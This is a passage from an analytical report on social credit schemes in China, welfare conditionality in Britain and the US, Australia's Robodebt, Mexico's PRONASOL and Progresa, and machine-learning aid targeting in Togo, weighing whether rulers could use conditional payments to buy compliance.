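The blacklists do the most harm to the people on them. By the end of 2018 the courts' list had blocked the purchase of 17 million airline tickets and 5.4 million high-speed rail tickets. A Wuhan court barred someone from leaving the country over a debt of 593.55 yuan, less than 90 dollars. But the lists are short. MERICS counted just over 700,000 people and companies on them in 28 model cities, equal to about 0.5 per cent of the population. Between 70 and 90 per cent of the entries were for people who had not paid what a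 court had ordered, though they could.

The commercial scores rely most on prediction, because they estimate how likely a customer is to pay. In 2015 the central bank let eight companies develop personal credit ratings, according to Fu and Hou. None received a permanent licence. The bank instead set up a joint company, Baihang Credit, as Oxford Analytica's *China will reform social credit for tighter discipline* recounts. Sesame Credit survived as a private rating that earns customers perks. It is separate from the official system. The government excluded the technology companies from that system because it feared side effects and a public backlash.

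Only the city schemes reward residents for good conduct in general. SCCEI counts 19 such schemes among about 330 cities. Fu and Hou count at least 62 local pilots, but their count includes places that only keep lists.

### How Rongcheng scores its residents

Rongcheng, on the eastern tip of Shandong province, has the best known of these schemes. The city starts every adult at 1,000 points and lists over 200 kinds of conduct that raise or lower the score. Each resident's total determines a grade from AAA to D. According to an article in a U.S. House of Representatives hearing record (2018), the city has 740,000 adults, and official documents must support every change of score, which limits penalties mainly to breaches of laws and regulations.

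These examples come from that article and from the South China Morning Post's visit in early 2019:

| Conduct | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Winning a city-level award, for example for heroism | +30 |
| Giving the village meeting room a television worth 3,000 yuan | +30 |
| Having a son in the army in Tibet | +10 |
| Spending eight hours installing a basketball hoop in the village | +2 |
| Getting a traffic ticket | −5 |
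| Complaining repeatedly online "in spite" | −10 each time |
| Petitioning near the site of a major government meeting | −50 |
| Petitioning in a "sensitive area" of Beijing | Straight to D |

Residents graded AAA got a free medical check-up, 30 cubic metres of free water a year, 300 yuan off their heating bill and better terms on bank loans. Those graded D lost access to government subsidies and could not apply for government jobs or bid for government contracts.

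The newspaper found no algorithm in the village of Jiakuang Majia. Yang Qiuyun, one of ten "information gatherers" there, walked around with pen and paper, noting what her neighbours had done. Each month she added up the points on an old calculator and put red stars and flags beside people's names on a public board. She said she no longer had time to farm. High scorers got rice, cooking oil and cash from the village committee. Nobody had lost a point in the scheme's first year.

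Rongcheng punished persistent petitioners. Under rules issued in July 2018, a man named Gao lost 950 points and fell to a D rating because he had complained online 95 times in three weeks about his mother's medical dispute. By contrast, a neighbourhood committee in Qingdao, in the same province, had arranged a welfare payment for a Mr Li when he threatened to petition. Rongcheng's rule set the same penalty for every persistent petitioner, so officials did not have to work out what each would accept. The rule deterred bluffs, but it also punished people with real grievances.

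Officials elsewhere had similar discretion over what counts as good conduct. SCCEI summarises research by Chuncheng Liu and Akos Rona-Tas on a scheme in a city of a million people, which they give the pseudonym Meritown. The scheme has the same starting score and grades, and a local government office runs it under the city's Party secretary and mayor. Traffic police and banks supply records, and neighbourhood and village staff report everyday conduct. Of its 389 rules, 124 reward people and 265 punish them. Two thirds of the punishable acts were already illegal, and punishing the rest extended official control into areas the law did not cover. During the Covid pandemic, officials quickly added a 10-point penalty for not wearing a mask and a 100-point reward for helping with disease control.

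Politics matters most at the severe end of Meritown's scale. Seventy-one offences lower a resident's grade immediately, and a quarter of them are political, more than any other type. Two thirds of the political offences involve petitioning the local government, although petitioning is legal.

### What the points are worth

The material rewards are too small to change most residents' behaviour much. Suppose a Rongcheng resident needs 50 more points to reach AAA. If water costs 4 yuan per cubic metre, the free water and heating discount are worth 420 yuan a year. At two points for eight hours' work, 50 points take 200 hours, so the resident earns about 2 yuan (30 US cents) an hour. Donations are no better, because 50 points cost 5,000 yuan at the rate paid for the television.

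The check-up and the cheaper loan add some incentive, but at these rates the scheme mostly attracts people who would have volunteered without a reward or who enjoy the public recognition. "It's for those old retirees who have nothing much to do every day," a young shopkeeper in Rongcheng told the newspaper. A taxi driver dismissed it as propaganda.

Public employees have far more at stake. Wang Shuhong, a senior member of staff at Rongcheng's main hospital, said that applicants needed at least an A for a permanent public post. She drove more carefully now, because she would lose points as well as money for a traffic offence. In Meritown everyone starts at A, so under a similar rule people there could stay eligible just by avoiding trouble. Oliver described this kind of incentive, a threat that takes almost no resources to maintain while nearly everyone complies. Meritown's public servants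 must also earn bonus points every year to remain eligible for promotion, and since 2020 volunteering has been the only way to earn them.

The scheme is therefore partly a way for the government to discipline its own staff. It monitors them more closely than it does ordinary residents, with penalties for playing cards at work, but also gives them more ways to earn points. Rural residents do worst. In Meritown, they are subject to 28 per cent of the penalties and get 6 per cent of the chances to earn rewards, while urban residents are subject to 12 per cent of the penalties and get 48 per cent of the chances.

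Even in schemes open to everyone, a few people collect most of the points. *Moral Digital Governance on the Ground*, a paper presented in August 2026, analyses 2,362,201 records of participation between 2019 and 2023 from Longshan, in northern China. The most active and highest-scoring group were *dama*, a colloquial word for middle-aged and older women, who had free time and knew the people running the scheme. Party members of working age came second. Some street cleaners and maintenance workers who had volunteered several times still had scores near zero, mainly because they lacked such connections. The scheme had published rules, but the people applying them still favoured their acquaintances.

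### Approval without participation

MERICS's *China's social credit systems are highly popular* reports the political scientist Genia Kostka's survey of 2,209 Chinese internet users between February and April 2018. Eighty per cent approved of social credit systems, 19 per cent were neutral and 1 per cent disapproved. More than 80 per cent used a commercial score, usually Sesame Credit, but only 7 per cent knew they were in a local government scheme. Of the 43 per cent who lived in a place with such a scheme, 11 per cent knew they were part of it.

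Participation was low too. MERICS reports that about 5 per cent of people in Xiamen, 1.5 per cent in Wuhu and 15 per cent in Hangzhou had activated their accounts, and that fewer still used them regularly. Unlike Meritown's scheme, these were voluntary, and people with low scores missed out only on minor rewards. In 44 later interviews, most citizens again approved of the local schemes but did not actively take part, partly because they did not know about the one where they lived.

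Approval was highest among older people and among wealthier, better educated city dwellers. Kostka argues that the well-off approve more because they get more of the perks. Many respondents also hoped the system would protect them from fraud and unsafe food, since it rates companies as well as people. Kostka reports in FES's *Closing Regulatory Loopholes or Imposing Total Control?* that three quarters thought Chinese society had a problem with trust. Most assumed that the security services could already see their data, so they did not expect social credit to make surveillance worse.

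Some of the approval may be preference falsification, with respondents giving a stranger the safe answer. Few of those who approved had encountered social credit in its official form, and liking deposit-free bicycle rental does not imply support for penalizing petitioning.

Xu, Kostka and Cao (2022), in *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China*, tested how much support for social credit depends on what people know about it, in an experiment with 750 college students in three regions. Telling students that the state could use the system for repression significantly reduced their support, by 12 per cent according to SCCEI's *Information Control and Public Support for China’s Social Credit System*. Telling them that the system helped to keep social order did not increase their support.

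The students had probably heard the second message already, since most of 650 state media reports on the system stressed its value for social order and only about 18 (2.8 per cent) portrayed it negatively. In a national survey of 2,028 internet users, support was higher among people who had learned of the system from state media. This is weak evidence that the coverage raises support, because people who trust the government may choose its media. The experiment is stronger evidence because the students came from the same universities and differed mainly in what the researchers told them, though older people may react differently. Most students kept their view, so ignorance alone does not explain the approval.

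The government therefore benefits somewhat from hiding the system's repressive side, and it can reward people openly without losing much goodwill. Recent official policy has moved in that direction.

### The rules since 2025

In March 2025 the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued guidelines for the whole social credit system. Yuzhong District Development and Reform Commission's *关于转发《中共中央办公厅、国务院办公厅关于健全社会信用体系的意见》的通知* (2026) forwards the full text to government offices in a district of Chongqing. The guidelines let local governments rate individuals and use the ratings as a reference when offering rewards, but the ratings may not include private information or information unrelated to credit. Officials may restrict someone's rights as a punishment only where a law or formal regulation allows it.

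The guidelines keep the blacklists. People listed for serious offences can lose access to government money, tax breaks and civil service jobs, and regulators are to add lists for areas including the property market and the internet. An internet list could include people because of what they post, depending on how regulators define a serious offence. During the pandemic, the city of Anqing blacklisted a resident for "causing panic" with a video of an ambulance collecting a suspected Covid patient.

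The government has since written national lists of punishments and rewards. In April 2026 it published a list of 14 punishments, according to GMT8 Press' *National Development and Reform Commission* (2026). In November the National Development and Reform Commission (the main planning agency) and the central bank issued a list of more than 200 rewards for trustworthy people and organisations, according to Wei's *事关守信激励措施 两部门作出部署* (2026), a report for the state news agency. Government departments provide some of the rewards, such as public honours, fast-track permits and fewer inspections, while airlines, banks and internet companies provide others, such as easier boarding, financial services and platform memberships. The list specifies who qualifies for each reward, which department certifies them and who must deliver it.

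Chongqing has gone further in protecting individuals. Its new rules, in force from 1 January 2027, cover people, companies and public bodies. Personal points can serve only as a reference for rewards and never as grounds for punishment, according to Chongqing Daily's *《重庆市公共信用评价管理办法》出台* (2026). The city must publish its criteria and methods. Anyone who disputes a rating must get an answer within five working days and can then request a review, which must finish within three. Companies, unlike individuals, get grades from A to D, and low grades bring more inspections.

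The promise covers only the points, so a person who defies a court judgment can still end up on a blacklist. A reward can also act as a penalty for people who don't get it. Suppose an office handles 100 applications a day and takes those from trustworthy people first. If 10 applicants have priority, the other 90 wait slightly longer than before, but if 90 have priority, the remaining 10 always come last, although no rule punishes them.

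### A price list that is the same for everyone

As individual incentives, the city schemes resemble a shop's loyalty programme, which is second-degree price discrimination in the modern sense. A retired woman who likes tidying the park and a young father who would need 500 yuan to give up his Saturday get the same offer. She accepts and is paid more than she needed, while he ignores it.

Most schemes also make very little use of prediction. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, found that Xiamen and Fuzhou calculate their scores with models much like those that lenders use, but with different data. Elsewhere, officials mostly add and subtract points based on administrative records, often in spreadsheets. Early plans to use more behavioural data were never carried out. Suzhou, for example, wanted to penalise video gamers using information from gaming platforms but never did. Nanyang does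 not collect information on residents' religion, genes or illnesses, according to the municipal government's trial measures for managing personal credit points, *《南阳市个人信用积分管理办法（试行）》*.

The rewards are equally uniform. In Suqian, everyone graded A+ gets 20 per cent off bus card top-ups of up to 200 yuan a month, a saving of at most 40 yuan a month, under the Suqian municipal government's *关于应用信用积分等级对守信个人实施联合激励的实施细则* (2025). They can also borrow three library books for two months. Such benefits are offered to everyone with a good record, not chosen according to what a particular resident would accept in return for loyalty.

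The evidence that the points change behaviour is weak. Wang says she drives more carefully, and Meritown's officials volunteer because their promotions depend on it. The Longshan records show who took part, but not how many would have helped without points. In Kostka's survey, 72 per cent said that a company's social credit rating had influenced what they bought, but this measures how shoppers respond to companies, not how people with scores behave. A city could learn much more by introducing its heating discount in some neighbourhoods a year before others and comparing how much people volunteered in each.

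To turn social credit into individually targeted cooptation, officials would have to vary the rewards according to each person's likely response, and offer them for political support or silence as well as for blood donations and careful driving. Scores alone would not be enough to do this, because a high score identifies people who took part in scored activities, including ambitious officials who would have preferred not to.

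The 2025 guidelines open one possible route by encouraging internet platforms to use big data to deliver rewards "precisely" to trustworthy people. If an airline had 1,000 free upgrades to give to a million certified travellers, it would probably offer them to people whom an upgrade might win from a competitor, much as the FTC's hypothetical pharmacy sent discounts to wavering customers. This would help the airline's sales, but it would help the government only if officials also told the airline whose political support was in doubt, which the guidelines don't instruct them to do.

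Collecting the necessary data could also reduce support for the government. *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?* (Chen and Zhan, 2025) reports two online experiments with more than 2,000 Chinese internet users, most of them under 40. Respondents largely accepted cameras in streets and housing estates, but they were much less supportive of tracking people's phones and monitoring how they used them. Support for surveillance fell further when the researchers mentioned that the state could use the data to watch everyone or to punish dissidents. The phone records that would help most in estimating the smallest reward a person would accept are thus among the data that people least want the government to have.

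## Welfare with conditions in Britain and the United States

China's social credit rewards are mostly too small to show how far money can influence someone's behaviour. Welfare benefits in democracies can make up nearly all of a person's income, and many governments make them depend on the recipient's behaviour, a practice called conditionality. Researchers have studied these schemes more closely than any ruler's payments, sometimes using records on more than a million people.

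British and American officials use these schemes to get claimants to work or look for work, not to secure political loyalty, and nobody loses a benefit because of a vote. The evidence is therefore relevant to how well conditional money changes people's behaviour and how often officials withhold it by mistake, but it cannot show whether the money would buy political support.

### How a British benefit sanction works

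Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for people of working age who are unemployed or poorly paid. In January 2026, about 8.4 million people were claiming it, and about 2 million of them could be sanctioned, meaning they could lose money for breaking its conditions (Webster, 2026, *Benefit Sanctions Statistics*).

Suppose a single woman of 30 misses a meeting with her work coach, the official who supervises her search for a job. Public Law Project's *Sanctionable Failures* (2025), a legal charity's report on claimants in Birmingham and Coventry, sets out what follows:

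1. An online message gives her seven days to explain. She agreed to attend such meetings when she accepted her "claimant commitment", the list of things she must do to be paid.
2. The work coach can accept a reason from an approved list. Otherwise the case goes to a separate decision maker, whom she will not normally speak to.
3. If the decision maker sees no good reason, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) stops her whole standard allowance, starting from the day of the missed meeting. It still pays any extra amounts for rent or children.
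4. She can ask the DWP to review the decision, and then appeal to an independent tribunal.

The government's guidance, *Universal Credit sanctions*, sets the length by the type of failure.

| Level | Typical failure | Length of an adult's first sanction |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Missing a meeting, for people whose only duty is to attend meetings | Until the claimant arranges a new meeting, which they must attend |
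| Low | Missing a meeting or a training course | Until the claimant complies, plus 7 days |
| Medium | Not doing enough to find work | 28 days |
| High | Turning down a job | 91 days |

Minor failures can cost more than serious ones, because a low-level sanction continues until the claimant meets a condition. Claimants in the charity's sample typically took 26 days to do so, sometimes because they did not know what the condition was. If the woman took as long, 7 more days would be added, and she would lose 33 days' allowance at £13.90 a day, or £459. She would have lost less, £389, if she had gone to the meeting but made too little effort to find work. The average court fine in 2024 was £283, and people on benefits can usually pay a fine in instalments. A sanctioned claimant who cannot afford food or heating can apply for a hardship payment, but this is a loan.

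In the year to October 2025 the DWP imposed 629,249 sanctions on 472,983 people. Officially, 90 per cent of sanctions are for missed meetings. Webster suspects that staff sometimes record a missed meeting as the reason when the real reason is something else, because a missed meeting is easier to prove.

### The government's own study

DWP's *The Impact of Benefit Sanctions on Employment Outcomes* (2023) tests whether sanctions get people into work. Sanctioned claimants had earned an average of £162 a month before their claim, compared with £349 for other claimants, so a simple comparison of the two groups would be misleading. The study uses two methods to account for this difference.

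The first measured how quickly about 600,000 people left Universal Credit, after adjusting for factors such as age, sex and benefit history. Sanctioned people counted as unsanctioned until the day of the sanction. After it, they left the benefit for a recorded wage at a rate 24 per cent lower than otherwise, and left without a recorded wage at a rate 86 per cent higher. When the analysts also counted people who took a poorly paid job and kept part of the benefit, a sanction slowed the move into work by only 3 per cent.

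The second method compared the earnings of 1.27 million people before and after the period when they had to look for work. Sanctioned claimants earned £34 a month less over the following six months than they otherwise would have, mainly because their jobs paid less. Those with a third sanction earned £94 a month less. According to the DWP, people who have lost their allowance settle for worse jobs. On this account, the penalty lowers their acceptance price, as the threat of punishment did in the earlier example of citizens paid to stay quiet.

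The £34 depends heavily on the adjustments. Before adjustment, sanctioned claimants' average earnings rose by £234 a month and other claimants' by £145, which would make sanctions look helpful. Sanctioned claimants were younger and started from lower earnings, so they may have had more room to improve. The DWP also admits that its first method does not fully meet current academic standards, because the method cannot account for differences missing from the department's records, such as motivation.

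The DWP finished a draft in August 2020 but withheld it until April 2023, after several freedom of information requests and three rulings by the information regulator. *Benefit sanctions evaluation context note, 6 April 2023* (DWP, 2023) explains that the department thought the findings misleading because they leave out people who comply to avoid a sanction. This objection is reasonable, because everyone in the study faced the same threat, so it could not show how far the threat changed behaviour. The DWP cites trials in which conditions backed by sanctions got people into work faster, and a survey in which 72 per cent of Universal Credit claimants agreed that possible sanctions made them more likely to look for work.

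Studies from other European countries mostly find that being sanctioned speeds up the return to work, though the jobs pay less. But those countries' schemes often insure people with a steady work history. Many Universal Credit claimants lack one, and a penalty cannot make an employer hire them.

### What sanctioned people did instead

The Welfare Conditionality project, run by six British universities, may help explain the DWP's figures. Its *Final Findings Report* (Dwyer, 2018) describes interviews with 481 people in England and Scotland who were subject to welfare conditions. The researchers interviewed 339 of them again about a year later, and 262 a third time.

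Of the 339 people, 241 had no lasting change in their employment. Most of the others moved between short, insecure jobs, and very few left benefits for steady work. The few who did usually credited personal help. One migrant said that a training provider had listened to her and got her the job, while sanctions were "a total opposite".

Many people applied for jobs they had no chance of getting, because work coaches counted applications. Others gave up the benefit. Harry, a man in his forties with depression, lost six months of benefit payments for missing appointments, fell behind with his rent and ended up sleeping on the street. Two years later he was homeless again and had stopped claiming. "I just can't be arsed with the stress for £70 a week," he said. One homeless man said a sanction had led him to deal drugs, which soon paid so well that he no longer needed the benefit.

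These cases fit the DWP's finding that sanctioned people were much quicker to leave the benefit without a recorded wage. They also suggest a limit on what conditions can do, because the government can't use them to influence anyone who stops claiming.

The researchers deliberately recruited people facing many kinds of difficulty, including homelessness and addiction, so the interviews cannot show how common such outcomes are. The study also had no comparison group of people not subject to conditions. Most interviewees accepted that benefits should come with responsibilities but objected to how officials applied this principle.

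### Arkansas, where most people already met the rule

Medicaid is the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. In June 2018 Arkansas became the first state to introduce a work requirement for some adults on Medicaid. People aged 30 to 49 had to spend 80 hours a month on work, training or community service, or qualify for an exemption, and report this online every month. Those who failed to comply for three months in a year lost their insurance, according to *How Will Medicaid Work Requirements Affect American Healthcare?*. By the time a federal judge stopped the scheme in April 2019, 18,000 adults had lost their insurance, and most of them had never filed a report.

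Sommers, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Medicaid Work Requirements In Arkansas*, surveyed low-income adults by telephone before, during and after the scheme. They subtracted the change among other ages in Arkansas from the change among Arkansans aged 30 to 49, then subtracted the same difference in Kentucky, Louisiana and Texas, which had no such rule. This removes the effect of anything that happened to all Arkansans, or to that age group in all four states.

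One study found that Arkansas's Medicaid work requirement raised the share of people without insurance by 7.1 percentage points, and that the rise mostly reversed after a court stopped the requirement. *The Impact of Arkansas Medicaid Work Requirements on Coverage and Employment* (2025) used national survey data instead and estimated a rise of 4.4 points. Neither study found a significant change in employment.

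Much of this is explained by the fact that over 95 per cent of the target group already met the rule or should have been exempt. Suppose the rule covers 100,000 people, 5,000 of whom neither work enough nor qualify for an exemption. Even if a fifth of the 5,000 find jobs because of the rule, employment rises by only one percentage point, which a survey of a few thousand people could easily miss. But all 100,000 have to report. If one in ten fails to report, and people who meet the rule or are exempt fail as often as the rest, 10,000 lose their insurance and 9,500 of them are false positives.

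Many people also did not know about the rule, so they could not respond to it. More than 70 per cent of the Arkansans surveyed in late 2019 were unsure whether it was in force. Among those aged 30 to 49 who had lost Medicaid in the previous year, half reported serious trouble paying medical debts and 64 per cent had put off taking medicine because of the cost. Some of them would have lost their insurance without the rule, so these figures are better evidence of the harm of losing Medicaid than of the harm of the rule. The survey's response rate was only 15 per cent, though the researchers weighted the answers to match the population.

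Supporters of such rules have reasons besides employment. Paragon Health Institute (2025), an American think tank, argues that they could make Medicaid more affordable and reserve it for the most vulnerable patients. That argument holds only if the state can distinguish the people it means to exclude from those who have only failed to report, which Arkansas did badly.

### The national rule

In 2025 Congress extended the idea to most of the country. The new rule applies to the part of Medicaid that most states added for adults on low incomes, which insured nearly 20 million people last year. From January 2027, many of these adults aged 19 to 64 must show 80 hours a month of work, study or community service, or an income of at least $580 a month, according to *Medicaid Work Requirements Start No Later Than January 1, 2027* (Paluzzi, 2026). Those exempt include pregnant women, people who are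 medically frail and parents of children aged 13 or younger. States will check each person twice a year.

Several states warned they would not be ready. In November 2026 the Trump administration let states wait until July 2027 before cutting anyone off, though they must still check who meets the rule. States have until 11 December to decide whether to wait. By late November about a dozen had said they would, while Iowa said it would start on 1 December as planned, according to ABC News' *Medicaid recipients face uncertainty over new work requirements* (2026). Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, want to repeal the rule, but President Trump could veto that.

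The same law tightened a work rule for SNAP, the federal programme that helps people buy food. The number of recipients fell by 14 per cent, from 41.7 million in June 2025 to 35.9 million in August 2026, faster than the government's budget forecasters had expected. The number halved in Arizona, where officials blamed their own difficulty applying the new rules. Nobody has yet established how many people left because they found work and how many lost food aid despite meeting the rules.

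States are paying for new computer systems to do the checking. If a system can confirm from wage records that someone works, that person doesn't have to report anything, which would prevent most of the errors made in Arkansas. Joan Alker, who studies Medicaid at Georgetown University, told the Associated Press that spending on technology would probably help, "assuming the technology works right".

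### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's government used software to look for people who had received too much in benefits, a scheme that became known as Robodebt. Staff had previously checked about 20,000 suspicious cases a year by hand. At its peak, the automated scheme started about 20,000 cases a week.

The software compared the income people had reported every fortnight while on benefits with their annual income in tax records. Where the two did not match, it divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income for every fortnight.

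Suppose a woman earned 2,000 Australian dollars a fortnight for half the year, lost her job, and claimed benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. Her annual income was 26,000 dollars, so the software assumed she had earned 1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights. If her benefit was meant to fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned, she appeared to have been overpaid by 500 dollars in each fortnight she claimed, and she received a demand for 6,500 dollars that she did not owe.

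Averaging works only for people with a steady income, and people who go on and off benefits rarely have one. But the department expected recipients to disprove the debt, often with payslips several years old. If they did not respond, it treated the average as fact.

When Australia's Federal Court approved a settlement over Robodebt in 2021, the judge found that the government had unlawfully demanded at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The government refunded the money, cancelled the remaining debts and paid A$112 million in compensation, and in 2025 agreed to pay A$475 million more. A Royal Commission, the country's highest form of public inquiry, in 2023 called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It heard from the mothers of young men who had killed themselves after receiving demands.

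People could appeal, but for years their appeals did not stop the scheme. In 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal that heard such cases, ruled several times that an average could not prove a debt. The department neither challenged the rulings nor changed its method. Because the tribunal did not publish them, hundreds of thousands of other people had no way to know that the debts claimed from them were based on the same error. The government gave up the method only in November 2019, when it was about to lose a test case in the Federal Court.

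### What stops officials using benefits for politics

Robodebt harmed people whatever their politics. A ruler who wanted to reward supporters or punish critics would need to choose whom to help or harm, and three features of these welfare systems make that difficult. The rules are public, so claimants can see what officials may demand. Claimants can appeal to a judge who does not work for the benefits department. Officials cannot withhold payments at will, because the law sets who qualifies and when they lose money. In China, by contrast, a block captain could raise a family's Dibao because the family promised to stop praying.

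The British protections have gaps. The law does not define a "good reason" for missing a meeting, so decision makers have some freedom. Claimants won 31 of the 36 completed appeals in the Public Law Project's sample, including 20 in which the DWP gave way before the hearing. The sample is small and these claimants had a caseworker's help, but the success rate in official figures for 2015 to 2017 was similar, at 81 per cent. In the internal reviews that come before an appeal, claimants without help won only 10 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent for those with help. The typical case took seven months from sanction to appeal, and by then the sanction had usually ended. An official who invented a missed meeting to punish a critic would probably lose in the end, but the critic would still go without money in the meantime.

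Mexico tried both kinds of welfare within ten years under the same party, the Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI), which governed from 1929 to 2000. President Carlos Salinas launched PRONASOL, the National Solidarity Programme, in 1988 after an election that many Mexicans thought he had stolen. It paid for projects such as electricity, paved roads and school repairs in communities that formed a committee and applied. The president's office had wide freedom to choose which communities got the money, and places that voted for the PRI received more per person.

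The World Bank's *World Development Report 2004* estimated that PRONASOL, which spent about 1.2 per cent of national income a year, reduced poverty by about 3 per cent. The report estimated that the same money would have reduced poverty by 13 per cent if divided equally among all Mexicans, and by 64 per cent if targeted perfectly at the poor.

President Ernesto Zedillo, also of the PRI, started Progresa in 1997. It paid cash to mothers in poor villages if their children went to school and the family attended health checks. The government chose the villages using census data, then surveyed their households and used a statistical formula to identify the poor ones. Local politicians had no role in the selection. The programme told recipients in writing that their payments did not depend on supporting any party.

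Progresa therefore also relied on predictions about individual households, but its formula predicted poverty, and the only conduct a family could lose its money for was missing school or clinic visits. Progresa differed from PRONASOL in who could change the result and for what reason.

Researchers disagreed for some years about whether Progresa won votes anyway. The government had introduced it in 320 randomly chosen villages about a year and a half before another 186, which allowed a fair comparison of how the two groups voted in the 2000 presidential election, the first the PRI had lost in 71 years. De La O (2013) found that turnout and the PRI's vote share were both a few percentage points higher where payments had started early. She thought the programme had brought supporters to the polls rather than changed minds. Imai, King and Velasco Rivera (2020) corrected errors in the data, including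 some in how villages were matched to voting districts, and found no effect on support for the ruling party.

The later analysis is more convincing because it corrects specific mistakes in the earlier one. Even if De La O was right, the gain would have come from gratitude or greater interest in politics, since nobody could lose the money because of how they voted.

Rules protect recipients only if their content is neutral, and Rongcheng's published penalties for petitioning were not. Governments can also abolish good rules. Progresa survived two changes of ruling party and two changes of name, but in 2019 President Andrés Manuel López Obrador replaced it with his own grants.

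## How well machines predict individuals

The formula that chose Progresa's families only had to estimate how poor each household was, which surveyors could check by visiting. A ruler who wanted to buy individual citizens' compliance would have to estimate how likely each person was to make trouble, what payment would change that, and whether the person kept the bargain. The closest evidence comes from studies that used software to predict people's poverty, income, survey answers or life events, and could check the predictions against the truth.

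### Whom a payment will move

A person's risk of protesting is different from the effect of paying that person, and a ruler who ranks people by risk can end up paying the wrong ones. Suppose a payment of 50 dollars changes three kinds of people as follows:

| | Chance of protesting without payment | Chance of protesting with payment | Protesters fewer for every 100 people paid |
|---|---|---|---|
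| Committed activists | 60 per cent | 58 per cent | 2 |
| Waverers | 20 per cent | 5 per cent | 15 |
| Contented people | 1 per cent | 1 per cent | 0 |

A ruler who pays the people most likely to protest gives his money to activists and prevents little protest. He does much better by paying the waverers, but to find them he has to predict how payment would change each person's behavior.

Ordinary records can mislead a ruler further, because they show what people did after any help they received. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) separates the risk a person would run without help from the risk seen in past data. If officials had already been paying the waverers, the records would show only 5 per cent of them protesting. Software trained on those records would rate them as fairly safe, and a ruler who trusted it would stop the payments that had kept them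 from protesting.

The effects of payments are also hard to learn because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the money. The ruler has to vary payments at random among similar people, as ZipRecruiter did with its prices. Detecting a halving of protest takes 47,000 people per level of payment. To learn whether a payment worked better on the younger half than on the older half, he would need roughly four times as many, even if the difference between the halves was as large as the average effect. Each half supplies only half the data, and the comparison combines the errors of two estimates.

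In *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (2025), Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues studied a charity's cash grants in rural Kenya. Because the charity had varied the timing of the grants at random, they could predict how much each household would consume without a grant and how much the grant would add. In their 2022 draft, which gives figures for 4,749 households, the poorest half would have consumed 45 per cent less per person without the money than the half that gained most. But the grant raised consumption by 64 per cent more in the half that gained most than in the poorest half. Households headed by middle-aged people tended to gain more, while those headed by the young or the old tended to be poorer.

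The published paper concludes that giving money only to the poorest made sense only for someone with an extremely strong preference for equality. In the draft's comparison of forecasting methods, households chosen by the simpler methods gained much less, mainly because those methods greatly overestimated their gains. A ruler could make the same mistake and pay people whose loyalty would not change. His task would also be harder, because he would have to measure changes in loyalty, while the economists measured household spending.

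### Togo: finding the poorest from phone records

Togo, a West African country of about 8 million people, launched the cash programme Novissi in April 2020, after lockdowns had stopped many people from working. Recipients got about 10 dollars every two weeks through their phones. The government had no register of incomes, and its last census dated from 2011. It first paid informal workers around the capital, identified by their occupations on the voter register, and then wanted to reach the rural poor.

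Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, describe how they helped to choose the recipients:

1. They used estimates of wealth from satellite images, which covered the country in squares 2.4 kilometres wide, to rank Togo's 397 cantons, its smallest administrative units. The government limited the programme to the poorest 100.
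2. Interviewers telephoned 8,915 people in those areas and asked about matters such as their possessions. The researchers turned the answers into a poverty score for each person.
3. The two phone companies provided their records. Software then learned which patterns of phone use went with a low score.
4. The software estimated a score for each subscriber who had recently used a phone, and the programme paid the people with the lowest scores among those who registered. It had enough money for 29 per cent of people in the 100 cantons.

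According to *Expanding Perspectives on Data Privacy* (2024), such records show who called or texted whom, when, for how long and through which phone mast, as well as the use of mobile data and mobile money (storing and sending money by phone). They don't include what people said.

The table compares this method with alternatives. Ranking accuracy is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen poor person (someone in the poorest 29 per cent) as poorer than a randomly chosen person who isn't poor. A coin toss scores 0.50 and a perfect method scores 1.

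| Way of choosing recipients | Ranking accuracy, rural programme | Share of the poor missed | Ranking accuracy, nationwide simulation | Share of the poor missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone records and machine learning | 0.70 | 53 per cent | 0.73 | 50 per cent |
| Everyone in the poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 0.64 | 61 per cent | 0.66 | 55 per cent |
| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 0.59 | 67 per cent | 0.68 | 52 per cent |
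| People who spent least on their phones | 0.57 | 68 per cent | 0.63 | 60 per cent |
| Informal workers, as in the capital | 0.45 | 78 per cent | 0.46 | 76 per cent |
| Formula based on a detailed household survey | No data | No data | 0.85 | 37 per cent |

If 290 of the 1,000 people in a rural area were poor and the programme could pay 290 people, phone records would direct 136 of the payments to poor people, compared with 113 if the government chose by prefecture and about 84 if it held a lottery. The household survey did much better than phone records, but Togo had not surveyed its whole population. Aiken and colleagues say the survey's figure is probably too favourable, because formulas based on such surveys become less accurate as they age.

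When the phone records or the software were about 18 months out of date, the share of payments that reached poor people fell by 10 to 14 per cent, which nearly cancelled the advantage over choosing recipients by area. The software also never assessed many poor people. In the countryside, 33 per cent of women owned a phone, compared with 71 per cent of men. About 40 per cent of eligible people tried to register, and more than a quarter of those who tried never succeeded.

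In Togo, predictions from phone records had a correlation of 0.41 to 0.46 with people's surveyed wealth or spending, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A correlation of 0.45 correctly places about 65 people in 100 in the richer or poorer half of the population, compared with 50 for a coin toss. Phone records were a useful improvement on Togo's other options for targeting emergency aid, but this level of accuracy is much less useful to a ruler who wants to pay each person as little as possible.

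Suppose a ruler could predict acceptance prices that well. In the earlier example, he needed 800,000 of 1,000,000 citizens to stay quiet, and offering everyone the same payment cost 64 million dollars. If he could sort citizens perfectly into halves with lower and higher acceptance prices, he would offer them 50 and 80 dollars respectively and spend 49 million, a saving of 23 per cent. If he put 35 in 100 people in the wrong half, his best offers would be about 59 and 92 dollars, and he would spend 61.5 million, a saving of 4 per cent. Using the full score instead of two groups would save a little more.

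### Kenya: changing habits to win a payment

Togo's government used its software for one round of payments, but people who face the same rule repeatedly can learn which habits it rewards. Lenders in Africa already have this problem. Many use phone data to set credit limits, and borrowers work out how to raise theirs.

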